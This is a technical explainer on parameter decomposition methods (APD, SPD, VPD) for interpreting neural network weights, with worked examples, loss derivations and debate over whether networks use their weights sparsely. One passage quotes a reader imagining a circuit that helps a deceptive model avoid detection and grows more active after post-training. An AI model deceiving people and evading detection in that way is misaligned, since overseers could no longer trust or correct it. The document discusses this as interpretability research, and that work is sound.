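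The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the rank of the weight matrix W. Bushnaq and colleagues used 20 subcomponents for the pentagon network's input matrix, which has rank 2. Only the subcomponents needed for the decomposition keep an appreciable size. The rest shrink towards zero, because a large superfluous subcomponent would disturb the output whenever SPD switched it on at random.

SPD represents a mechanism with a rank above one as a group of subcomponents that are active on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues could identify these groups by eye in their toy models, but larger networks need a clustering algorithm. Their 2026 paper on VPD provides one, although they found most subcomponents interpretable without it and seldom used it.

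### Predicting causal importance

In place of an attribution, SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance g_c(x), which limits its mask, the number that multiplies it:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c, with r_c anywhere between 0 and 1

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ

The importances are valid if the network gives the same output with W′ as with W for every choice of the numbers r_c in all layers at once. A subcomponent's importance is thus the lowest level to which it can be scaled down, along with others, without changing the output.

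This differs from testing whether removing a single subcomponent changes the output. Suppose either of two subcomponents is enough to push a signal past a threshold, and a later layer depends only on whether the signal has passed it. Removing one subcomponent has no effect, but removing both does. If both had importance 0, the definition would allow both masks to be 0 at once, so at least one must have a high importance even though removing it alone doesn't change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues mention the related case of self-repair, in which the rest of a network makes up for a missing part.

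Finding g by testing ablations on each input would take far too long, so SPD trains small networks to predict it. Each subcomponent has its own predictor, with a single hidden layer of 16 units in most of the experiments. The predictor's only input is v_c · a, the dot product of the subcomponent's vector v_c and the activation a. Its output is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, but Bushnaq and colleagues leave a slope of 0.01 beyond one end of the range or the other, because a completely flat function would have zero gradient there.

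A predictor that takes only one number as input can misjudge whether a subcomponent matters, because that may depend on what later layers do with the subcomponent's output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a predictor with access to more of the network might identify more subcomponents as idle, and they see no objection in principle to more elaborate predictors. In a sparse autoencoder, an elaborate encoder raises the suspicion that it has created a feature the network doesn't represent. SPD's predictor has less scope for this because it can only set the lower limit of a mask. Even when it predicts an importance of 0, the mask is still a random number that the predictor does not control.

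### Random masks and the penalty on importance

No one can try every choice of the numbers r_c, so SPD draws each of them at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. Every mask is then a uniform random number between g_c(x) and 1. The stochastic reconstruction loss is the difference between the masked network's output and the target's output, averaged over S draws:

L_stochastic = (1/S) Σ_s D( f(x; W′ with draw s), f(x; W) )

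One draw of the r_c values per training step was enough in the experiments. Masking all the layers at once makes this loss noisy, so SPD adds a layerwise loss that masks one matrix at a time and uses the original weights for the others. Adding it should hardly affect which solution is best, because if the subcomponents sum to the weights, masking one layer is the special case of the main loss in which every r_c in the other layers equals 1.

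Both reconstruction losses are lowest when every importance is 1, because then nothing is ever ablated. SPD therefore charges for importance:

L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p, summed over the subcomponents of every layer l

and minimises the total

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

Gradients pass through the masks to the predictors. The penalty pushes g down, and if this makes the output worse, the reconstruction losses push it back up. Gradients also reach the subcomponents, including idle ones, since a subcomponent with importance 0 still has a nonzero mask on almost every draw. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is one reason SPD is more stable than APD. They kept β₁ and β₂ at 1 in all their experiments and set β₃ between 0.000005 and 0.003, with p equal to 1 or 2. Goodfire compares the effect to turning the network into a mixture of experts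 in which each expert is as small as possible.

A value of p = 2 would be a mistake in a sparse autoencoder because the penalty would reward splitting a latent into ever more copies. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces one latent with a coefficient of 1 with two identical latents, each with a coefficient of ½. The reconstruction is the same, but the sum of squares falls from 1 to ½. Such penalties therefore keep p at 1 or below.

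In SPD the corresponding split gains nothing. Replace an important subcomponent u vᵀ with two halves, ½u vᵀ and ½u vᵀ, with masks m₁ and m₂. Together they contribute

½(m₁ + m₂) u vᵀ

which equals the original only if both masks are 1. Each half therefore needs an importance of about 1, and the penalty rises from 1 to 2, whatever the value of p. The coefficient in an autoencoder says how much of a direction there is, and two latents can share that amount between them. Causal importance says how much of a subcomponent has to remain, and half a subcomponent has to remain in full if the whole one did.

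For the same reason, changing a subcomponent's size does not by itself change its importance, so SPD does not need to fix the length of u and v the way Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of their dictionary's directions. Small errors in g also do little harm. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0.95, SPD can shrink it by up to 5%, but anyone using the decomposition can leave it at full size.

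This argument applies only when both halves are needed on the same inputs. A split can still lower the penalty if its parts are needed on different inputs, and that is how SPD chooses between decompositions that are equally faithful to the weights.

### A two-by-two identity matrix

The choice is easy to follow for a network that consists of the two-by-two identity matrix I and nothing else. Let its inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Written out with a semicolon between the rows, its splits along the axes and along the diagonals are:

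axis split: I = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

diagonal split: I = ½[1 1; 1 1] + ½[1 −1; −1 1]

The second is the first rotated by 45 degrees. Both have a faithfulness loss of zero.

Take the input (1, 0). In the axis split, the two parts produce (1, 0) and (0, 0). With masks m₁ and m₂ the output is

(m₁, 0)

so the first part has to stay whole and the second can have any mask. Their importances are 1 and 0, and the importance penalty is 1. In the diagonal split, the parts produce (½, ½) and (½, −½), and the masked output is

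( ½(m₁ + m₂), ½(m₁ − m₂) )

This equals (1, 0) only if both masks are 1, so both importances must be 1 and the penalty is 2. The input (0, 1) gives the same totals, with the two axis parts swapped. SPD's penalty is therefore lower for the axis split, which needs one part on each input, than for the diagonal split, which needs two.

Suppose the predictors nevertheless gave the second part a low importance g in both splits, and gave the first part an importance of 1. The second part's mask is then g + (1 − g)r, and the outputs for the input (1, 0) are as follows.

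| Importance g of the second part | Random number r | Mask | Output, axis split | Output, diagonal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Averaged over all values of r, the squared error of the diagonal split is 0.167 for g = 0 and 0.107 for g = 0.2. It reaches zero only at g = 1. With β₃ = 0.003, raising g from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.0006 to the penalty and reduces the error by 0.06, so training raises the importance to nearly 1. The axis split has no error at any g, and its second importance falls to 0.

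APD has the same preference only if the researcher picks the right k. This network is linear, so its attributions are exact, and each equals the length of the part's output divided by √2. On the input (1, 0), the axis parts have attributions of 0.71 and 0, and the diagonal parts have 0.5 each. With k = 1, the axis part with the larger attribution reproduces the output perfectly, while either diagonal part alone gives a squared error of ½. With k = 2, APD always uses both parts, so either split reproduces every output. The rank penalty is also the same for both splits, so the loss doesn't favor either one.

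If the inputs were (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead, the diagonal split would be sparser by the same calculation. The weights restrict which sets of parts are allowed, and the data determine which of those sets is sparsest.

When all four inputs occur equally often, no faithful pair of rank-one parts can handle each of them with a single part. But APD with k = 1 can combine all four parts, two from the axis split and two from the diagonal split, with two filler components of −½I each. The four parts add up to 2I, and the fillers bring the total back to I. On every input, the part that points along the input has the largest attribution and reproduces the output by itself. The faithfulness and minimality losses are both zero, and the rank penalty is 1. The genuine alternative for k = 1, a single component equal to I, has a rank penalty of 2. APD's loss is therefore lower for the spurious solution,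 which is a small version of the expert networks with their leftover component.

SPD's random masks penalize the counterfeit because they can turn the fillers partly on. For example, if the two idle diagonal parts draw masks of 0.2 and the fillers draw masks of 0.8 on the input (1, 0), the output is (0.4, 0) instead of (1, 0). The squared error averages 0.125 over all draws, even if SPD builds the fillers from rank-one pieces. The ordinary axis split has no error but needs 1.5 parts on average, half a part more than the counterfeit. The counterfeit therefore has a lower SPD loss only if β₃ is above 0.25, more than 80 times the largest value that Bushnaq and colleagues used.

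### Where the losses impose sparsity

In APD, sparsity comes from the switches s_c(x), which activate exactly as many components as k allows. The faithfulness loss does not favor few components over many, and the minimality loss only trains the components to work within the number allowed. If a target used half of its mechanisms on every input, APD would still run with k components, and the only sign of the mismatch would be a minimality loss that stayed high. The number of active components per input is therefore an assumption the researcher makes rather than a result of APD. The simplicity loss separately favors low rank.

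SPD has no such quota and encourages sparsity through a single term, β₃ Σ|g|^p. If β₃ were 0, any set of subcomponents that sums to the weights would be optimal with every importance at 1, so the loss would not favor the axis split over the diagonal one. Bushnaq and colleagues note that in an ideal case, with no batch noise, no rounding and no effect from idle mechanisms, any β₃ above zero would be enough to make the intended decomposition the best one. An extremely small β₃ would then only break ties among decompositions that reproduce the target perfectly.

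Real networks fall short of the ideal case, since mechanisms in superposition interfere with each other slightly even when they are idle. A finite β₃ then trades accuracy for sparsity. The identity matrix shows the size of the effect. For the one part that matters on the input (1, 0), the average squared error is (1 − g)²/3 and the penalty is β₃g for p = 1. Leaving out the layerwise loss, their sum is lowest at

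g = 1 − 1.5β₃

The importance is 0.9955 with β₃ = 0.003, but it would be 0.7 with β₃ = 0.2, and the masked network would then get the answer noticeably wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning sign if no importance reaches 1 on most inputs. They also advise checking that the reconstruction error is no larger than interference could explain, and that SPD recovers known mechanisms, such as an identity matrix deliberately inserted into the network.

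The number of subcomponents an input needs is thus partly an empirical result. SPD can show that a matrix is not used sparsely at all, as it should for an identity matrix whose inputs point in many directions, because both of its subcomponents matter for nearly every input. But the unit of counting, a rank-one matrix within one layer, is fixed beforehand. A mechanism of rank 50 adds 50 to the penalty each time the network uses it, and one that spans three layers adds at least 3, so SPD still favours mechanisms that lie within a single layer.

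A low count is also only as trustworthy as the reconstruction loss behind it, and random masks seldom test severe ablations. On average, they leave an idle subcomponent at half its size. With 100 idle subcomponents, the chance that a draw puts all their masks below one half is about 1 in 10³⁰. SPD can therefore reach a low loss without ever being tested with most of the idle subcomponents nearly removed. VPD addresses this gap by searching for the masks that increase the reconstruction loss the most.

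## The case that sparsity is better justified in the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that decomposing a network's weights assumes less about how the network represents things than decomposing its activations. They also argue that the network's architecture and weights constrain the possible decompositions more tightly than activation data constrain a dictionary. Separate theoretical work describes how one set of weights could hold many sparsely used mechanisms.

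### A weaker premise

Writing an activation as a ≈ Dz assumes that features correspond to directions, that their contributions add up, that one dictionary serves every input, and that each input uses few of the dictionary's directions. The premise behind VPD is only that a typical network does not need all its mechanisms on every input. A mechanism may read a single direction, a whole plane or a dense code, so this premise is compatible with the circular representation of weekdays, which a dictionary has to break into separate latents.

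The premise is weaker in the sense that it assumes less about representation, but activation sparsity does not imply it. The example of the layer that passes the pentagon's activation on unchanged showed this.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its parameters on each input. They argue that a network without this property would have no separable parts, but this goes too far. A machine for adding two-digit numbers uses its units column and its tens column on every sum, and the columns are still separate parts. However, a method that tells parts apart by when the machine uses them could not find the columns. The argument therefore shows that parameter decomposition depends on the assumption, but not that every way of understanding a network does. Bushnaq and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks appeared to leave some parameters unused on each input.

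The premise also doesn't guarantee the kind of decomposition these methods are designed to find. A network that used 60% of its mechanisms on every input would satisfy the premise, but decomposing that network would not give short explanations. SPD and VPD also require each piece to have rank one and lie in a single matrix. The premise is a reason to try these methods, but only measurement can show whether a few pieces are enough.

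### Staying within the original architecture

Because a transcoder is much wider than the MLP sublayer it replaces, it can compute functions that the original sublayer could not compute with any weights. Take a layer with one input, one ReLU neuron and one output. Whatever its weights and biases, its output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. A transcoder with three hidden units can compute

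ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. If the training data happened to contain only inputs below 1, this function would match a layer that computes ReLU(x) perfectly. It would then fail on larger inputs, because its internal structure has nothing to do with the layer's.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoder users need a fairly clear idea of the computation's form before they can choose a suitable replacement architecture. They regard feature splitting as one result of choosing badly. Parameter decomposition avoids this choice because any combination of its components, whole or partly ablated, is a weight vector that the original architecture could have. The same procedure applies to both attention and MLP sublayers, which researchers have struggled to decompose with a single activation-based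 method.

An explanation that shares the network's form should also be easier to turn into an edit. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They picked a rank-one subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons and changed its write direction so that the model would predict the letter "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. They also edited the same matrix with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains low-rank additions to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off between the intended change and the side effects. With 10 examples, it did better on the tokens around the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that such edits are possible but not that they are generally reliable.

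The architectural argument is incomplete because it covers each combination of components but not the rule that selects them. VPD's rule is a separate transformer that takes the target's hidden activations from all layers as input and sets the importances at every token. The masked network can therefore have different weights at each token, which the original network cannot. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case, much like the expert networks, with one made-up component for each training example. Each component is a valid setting of the original architecture, but together they are only a lookup table. The requirement that ablations work in any combination excludes this case.

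### Adding up to the real weights

A dictionary is trained to reproduce activations, and different computations can produce the same activations. Parameter components have to add up to the target model's weights. In the 67-million-parameter model, VPD decomposed 24 matrices, and the components have to match all of their roughly 28 million entries. Braun and colleagues point out that this is stricter than matching behaviour, since networks with different weights can behave identically.

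The components also add up to the original weights whatever the input, so with all of them at full size, the decomposed network is the original network, even on text unlike anything in the training data. A dictionary's reconstruction may get worse on such text. The importances have no such guarantee either, because the network that predicts them is also trained on data.

SPD only trains its subcomponents to approach the right sum. VPD makes the sum exact by adding a remainder to each matrix:

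Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Adding a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error back to its output would also make it exact, but that error is a new vector for each input, while Δ is one fixed matrix. VPD also gives Δ an importance of zero on every input, so removing it should not affect the output, and another loss term keeps Δ small.

Removing the remainders had little effect in practice. Without them, and with every subcomponent unmasked, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the target model, which had reached 2.72 after about 82% of its training compute. The unmasked subcomponents therefore account for nearly all of the model's performance. But as the expert networks showed, a correct sum is weak evidence that the individual subcomponents are real.

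### Mechanisms across dimensions, heads and layers

Training changes one long vector of weights, so Braun and colleagues consider parameter space the natural place to look for the mechanisms a network has learned. The zero vector implements none of these mechanisms and the full weight vector implements all of them, so they expect individual mechanisms to lie in between. A vector in this space can have nonzero entries in any number of neurons or layers. It can also act on a plane or larger subspace of activations, which a single dictionary direction cannot represent.

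VPD provides an example of a mechanism that crosses architectural boundaries. An attention sublayer has several heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. Each head has its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens, determined by query and key matrices that score how well each token matches the tokens before it. In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, one head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but several other heads also attended substantially to that token.

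Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with weights in several heads. The pair contributed most to attention between nearby tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. This is evidence from a trained network, though only for one behaviour in a small model. The query subcomponent was important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, so VPD can represent a mechanism that is almost always in use, even though its loss favours rare use.

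These subcomponents can span heads because a single matrix holds the weights of all heads in a layer. Finding mechanisms that span layers or have a rank above one depends on the later clustering step. VPD's clustering algorithm compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose query and key pieces work at different positions. Parameter space can contain such mechanisms, but current methods do not search for them directly.

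### How many circuits fit in a network

None of this explains why a network would have many sparsely used mechanisms. One possible reason is lack of space. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) showed how to build a large network that does the work of many small ones, provided that only a few of them are active at a time. If T small networks have n weights each and k of them are active at once, the large network needs on the order of kTn weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network of width d can emulate sparse circuits of yes-or-no operations that are about d^1.5 wide.

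The 2024 calculation underestimated how errors build up over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected it with a new construction. They start with T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and a large network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits have to share neurons. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and arranges the copies so that neurons from different circuits overlap in at most one place. The large network's weight matrix is then

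W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

w_t is the weight matrix of circuit t. U_t reads the circuit's inputs by averaging over their copies in the previous layer, and E_t distributes the circuit's results over the copies in the next layer. Each term belongs to one circuit, and the terms add up exactly to W, which is the structure parameter decomposition looks for.

Sharing neurons causes interference. An active circuit leaks some of its signal into idle circuits that share its neurons. The idle circuits' weights are still part of W, so in the next layer they process the leaked signal and pass some of it back as noise. The more circuits there are, the more noise returns, even if nearly all of them are idle. If z circuits are active at once, the typical error after the first layer is proportional to

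√( z T d² / D² )

and grows with depth. To keep even the worst errors smaller than the signal, the number of circuits can be at most about

T_max ≈ D² / (z² d²)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For comparison, the number of features that a layer can store without computing on them grows exponentially with D.

The result requires the number of active circuits z to be far smaller than D/d. Idle circuits must have activations of zero and be unaffected by small amounts of noise, which is possible if the inputs to their ReLUs stay below zero. The weights of different circuits must also be uncorrelated. Linsefors and Bushnaq say that a more complicated construction could do without the zero activations and the uncorrelated weights.

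A network 1,000 neurons wide has room for 250 circuits that are each 4 neurons wide, if no two circuits share neurons. Without its constants and logarithms, the formula allows 62,500 circuits if one is active at a time and 2,500 if five are. If 16 are active, it allows about 244, which is fewer than would fit without sharing. In this construction, sharing neurons therefore lets a network hold more circuits only if few of them are active at once.

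Bushnaq and Mendel infer that there is no superposition in parameter space, because the circuits cannot outnumber the weights. This would be an advantage over activations. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows infinitely many codes for the same activation, but parameter components need not outnumber the dimensions of their space. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a rank of at most 1,000, but it can have up to a million linearly independent rank-one components because it has a million entries. If the components are linearly independent, only one set of masks produces a given masked weight vector, though this does not determine which components to use.

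The same construction shows that activations can be hard to interpret even when the weights have a simple structure. A circuit's internal variables may be dense or nonlinear, and a real network could spread one circuit's steps over many layers, so a single layer would show only intermediate results. But the activations in the construction are still sparse at the level of whole circuits, because idle circuits contribute nothing to them. The theory is therefore a reason to give up one-dimensional features, but it still relies on sparse activity.

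### Whether trained networks are crowded

Linsefors, Bushnaq and Mendel proved that suitable weights exist, assuming, among other things, that activity is sparse. The proofs do not show that training finds such weights. Bushnaq and Mendel say that real networks probably do not work exactly like their construction, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in a way that would favour it.

There is a little evidence from trained networks. Linsefors trained toy networks with one layer of computation and found that their circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate the interference a deeper layer would receive, the circuits did connect sparsely. She describes these experiments as preliminary. They also concern a different kind of sparsity, in which each circuit uses few neurons but could still be active on every input. *Compressed Computation*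 (2025) notes that theoretical constructions generally rely on weights that are sparse in this sense, with nearly all entries zero or negligible.

Neuron activity in real models does not test the theory well. The basic construction implies that very few neurons are active at once, but about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that a network could also suppress noise with pairs of active neurons, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat both when x is below 0 and when x is above 1. This reconciles the theory with GPT-2, but it means frequent neuron activity would not be evidence against the theory.

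*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the construction with hand-coded weights. Each of 557 circuits had to rotate a two-dimensional vector several times if an on-off signal was on, and output zero otherwise. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, less than half the 2,228 that separate circuits would need. With up to three circuits active at once, the average circuit did better than a constant guess for the first three of five rotations. But at least one circuit failed by the second rotation when two were active, and on the first when three were. Noise had begun to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, which let in more noise.

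In the discussion of that experiment, one of the researchers says that the error predictions work when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At this width, that means fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit without any sharing, so the quadratic advantage appears only in wider networks. At a width of 10,000, the same threshold would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing.

Trained models may be far below this limit. Bushnaq reports that in his early decompositions of models like GPT-2 Small, a layer rarely had more rank-one pieces than neurons. He doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight, and welcomes this because it would leave fewer circuits to interpret. But having fewer circuits would also weaken the theoretical case for parameter sparsity. The theory requires sparse use only when circuits have to share neurons, so a network with enough neurons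 for all its circuits could run them all on every input. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that models may rely on a smaller number of general circuits, such as one that handles every sequence ending in "Paris". Such circuits could still be sparsely used, but the reason would have to be the structure of the data rather than a shortage of neurons.

### Flat directions in the loss landscape

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. A direction in parameter space is flat if moving the weights along it leaves the loss unchanged, and a landscape with many flat directions is called degenerate. Parameter sparsity is a claim about flatness on individual inputs. If a component P is idle on input x, then

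f(x; θ − sP) = f(x; θ) for every s between 0 and 1

Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that if real weight vectors are sums of circuits, the loss landscape might reveal the individual circuits.

Flatness on a single input, where changing the weights leaves the output unchanged, is too common to be much evidence that weights are used sparsely. Suppose an m-by-n matrix W receives a nonzero activation a. Adding a matrix M to W leaves the output unchanged whenever Ma = 0. This puts m conditions on the mn entries of M, so m(n − 1) dimensions are flat. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, that is 999,000 dimensions out of a million, even if its entries are random. A single rank-one part, W a aᵀ/‖a‖², also reproduces the output on a. Every matrix is therefore sparse in this sense on any one activation. The substantial claim is that one fixed set of parts works for the whole dataset, with most parts idle on most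 inputs.

Flatness of the average loss doesn't establish this claim either. If the network needs a component on one input in a thousand, removing it changes the output on that input, so the component's direction is generally not flat on average. Directions that are flat across the whole dataset are changes that never matter, such as changes to weights the network doesn't need. A network could have many such directions and still use all its remaining weights on every input.

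The link to degeneracy would support parameter sparsity more strongly if training favoured weights that split into sparsely used parts. As of 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel had only planned to study whether it does, using singular learning theory, which relates flat directions to what a model learns. The 2026 VPD paper still assumes that models use their mechanisms selectively.

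## The case that the assumption has only moved

Bushnaq and colleagues take for granted that models use their weights selectively, while Braun and colleagues had written only that they "suspect" this of many models. A sceptic can therefore say that parameter decomposition keeps the sparsity assumption and merely applies it to the weights. The parts of this case come from different people, most of whom don't accept its conclusion. A reader of the VPD announcement doubted that transformers are sparse at all. Braun and colleagues pointed out that parameter components imply a dictionary for the activations, and the remaining parts of the case are algebra.

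### A reader's doubt

In a comment on *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the LessWrong post that announced VPD, the reader wrote that the method relies on sparsity across tokens, because it looks for components that affect only a small share of them. The reader added that transformers don't seem very sparse, and that the circuits that matter most may be useful on many tokens. A circuit that helps a deceptive character avoid detection might be active on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but much more often after post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) if it were driving dangerous deception. Still, the reader would not be surprised if small transformers had complete sparse explanations, because the world they model probably has one. Sparsity would then be primarily a property of the data and only secondarily of the network.

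One of the VPD researchers replied that the method does find components that the model uses on nearly every token, such as the query and key pair behind previous-token attention. The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. In theory, the correct separation has a lower loss if the circuits are even occasionally idle, unless they are always idle together. The researcher did not know how well this works in practice for two circuits that the model uses often.

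### Two penalties

The training objectives of a sparse autoencoder and of SPD have the same form:

sparse autoencoder: error in the activation + α Σ|z_i|

SPD: error in the output under ablation + β₃ Σ|g_c|

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition each add a penalty for the units in use, and a large enough penalty makes any network look sparse. If a single direction is present at strength s and the autoencoder reconstructs it at strength z, the loss (s − z)² + αz is lowest at z = s − α/2, or at z = 0 if s is below α/2. The autoencoder therefore drops features weaker than α/2.

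SPD has a similar threshold. Take a subcomponent that contributes s to one output, and suppose no other subcomponent affects that output. As with the identity matrix, but scaled by s², the average squared error is s²(1 − g)²/3, and the total loss is lowest at

g = 1 − 1.5β₃/s², or g = 0 if s² is below 1.5β₃

With β₃ = 0.003, SPD sets the importance of any such subcomponent to zero when its contribution is below about 0.067, even if the network uses it on every input.

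A layer might have 1,000 subcomponents, each contributing 0.05 to its own output on every input. Keeping them all adds 1,000 × 0.003 = 3 to the loss, while treating them all as idle adds an average error of 1,000 × 0.05²/3, or about 0.83. The loss is therefore lowest when no subcomponent is counted as important, so SPD would report an L0 of zero even though the layer uses every subcomponent on every input.

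This would show up in the reconstruction error, which is a third of the squared length of the layer's output. A low count is therefore evidence of sparse use only when the reconstruction error is also small. The sceptic is right on this point, and it applies equally to dictionaries. That doesn't mean SPD always finds sparsity, because a subcomponent with a large effect on every input keeps an importance near 1 on all of them.

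VPD has a second charge, which raises a harder problem. Bushnaq and colleagues found that limiting subcomponents to rank one does not make them simple enough, because the sum of several independent mechanisms can also have rank one. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions that never occur together, and a neuron responds to both:

u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ = u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ

On an input that contains v₁, the single part on the left has importance 1. If the two parts on the right replace it, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance 0 because it reads nothing, so the importance penalty is the same. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is important. For example, if this penalty is the frequency raised to the power 1.1 and each direction occurs on 10% of inputs, the penalty is 0.159 for the two narrow parts together and 0.170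 for the broad part.

VPD would choose the narrow parts, although the weights are the same in both descriptions. Braun and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to find a "cat" mechanism and a "car" mechanism, and to find a "cat or car" mechanism only if the network has specific machinery for that combination. In this example, we can't tell from the matrix whether it does, so the result depends on VPD's preference for rarer use, much as the choice between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well depends on a sparsity penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that VPD's penalty on frequent use, or any of their other losses, is the best choice.

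### From sparse weights to a sparse code

Suppose the penalties have done no harm and a decomposition is correct. Its sparsity still implies a sparse code for activations. Take one weight matrix W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ. Its output on an activation a is

y = Wa = Σ_c (v_c · a) u_c

Let S be the small set of subcomponents with importance 1 on this input, and let all the others have importance 0. Mechanistic faithfulness allows every mask outside S to be zero. The network's final output therefore stays the same if the layer passes on only

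y_S = Σ_{c in S} (v_c · a) u_c = Uz

The columns of U are the write directions. The coefficient z_c is v_c · a if c is in S, and zero otherwise. U is the same for all inputs and may have more columns than y has entries, while z has few nonzero entries. This is the formula for activation sparsity, with U as the dictionary.

So if the useful part of a layer's output has no sparse code, no rank-one decomposition of that layer's weights can be sparse. Anyone who doubts sparse codes of this kind should also doubt sparse rank-one decompositions. Components of higher rank are less restrictive, because a component of rank r can write anywhere in an r-dimensional subspace. y_S is then a sum of vectors from a few subspaces, which could include the plane that holds the circle of weekdays. But in SPD and VPD, such a component uses r columns of U.

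The derivation covers y_S, the part of the output that the network needs, and not y itself. The difference between them is whatever the idle subcomponents write, and it can be large. For example, when feature 1 is present alone in the pentagon network, the output matrix produces the familiar readings

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The subcomponent for feature 1 writes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the other four write the remaining entries. The squared length of those four entries is 1.5, compared with 1 for feature 1's contribution. The threshold and the ReLU then remove the four entries. A standard sparse autoencoder trained on y would have to reconstruct them, but parameter decomposition can leave them out because they don't affect the network's output.

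This makes the implied code more like that of an end-to-end sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the network's output with as few active latents as possible. Braun and colleagues note this resemblance and also contrast APD with transcoders. A transcoder latent uses a threshold to filter out interference from overlapping directions, whereas APD uses attributions. In SPD and VPD, the importance predictor does this filtering, so a rule from outside the network determines which entries of z are nonzero.

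Unlike a dictionary, U must also meet the conditions on the weights. The read directions fix the sizes of the coefficients, and a new set of directions can replace the old one only if the pairs still sum to W and the idle ones can still be ablated with little effect on the output. The code has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's, but fewer codes are allowed.

### Inputs that choose the parts

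These restrictions don't remove the influence of the data. Let d₁, …, d_n be perpendicular directions of length one that span a layer's input space, and suppose each input is a sum of k of them. For any matrix W,

W = Σ_i (W d_i) d_iᵀ

On each input, k of these parts have a nonzero output and the rest output zero whatever their masks, so k parts are always enough. The derivation uses no property of W, so it works for a random matrix as well as a trained one. This result for weights parallels Heap and colleagues' finding that random transformers have sparse, explainable latents.

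Braun and colleagues expect the read directions of components to generally line up with the activations that occur, and the write directions to line up with the output's gradients, meaning the changes the output is sensitive to. The data therefore directly shape each component's read direction, while the rest of the network shapes its write direction.

The two-by-two identity matrix shows how the number of parts a split needs depends on the inputs. Suppose each input coordinate is nonzero with probability p, independently of the other, and varies continuously when nonzero. The axis split needs one part for each nonzero coordinate, or 2p on average. The diagonal split needs both parts unless both coordinates are zero, or 2(1 − (1 − p)²) = 4p − 2p² on average.

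| Probability p that a coordinate is nonzero | Parts needed, axis split | Parts needed, diagonal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0398 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.9998 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

For very sparse inputs, the axis split needs about half as many parts. For fully dense inputs, there is no difference.

With dense inputs that have no preferred direction, the tie extends to every pair of perpendicular axes. Let q₁ and q₂ be any two perpendicular directions of length one. Then I = q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ, and with masks m₁ and m₂ the squared error on input a is

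(1 − m₁)²(q₁ · a)² + (1 − m₂)²(q₂ · a)²

This is zero only if both masks are 1, unless a is perpendicular to q₁ or q₂, which has probability zero. Every such split therefore needs two parts on almost every input. Fractional importances don't distinguish the splits either, because the loss then depends on how large q₁ · a and q₂ · a tend to be, and that is the same for every choice of axes when the inputs are symmetric under rotation.

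This is arguably the right answer. Braun and colleagues argue that a d-dimensional linear map on language data should remain a single d-dimensional component, because splitting it further would not lower APD's loss. SPD and VPD would represent the 2×2 identity matrix as two subcomponents that are always active together. But the same matrix has two separate mechanisms when its inputs are one-hot, and two different ones when its inputs lie along the diagonals. The sceptic is therefore right that, for a purely linear network, the inputs determine how the map is divided into mechanisms.

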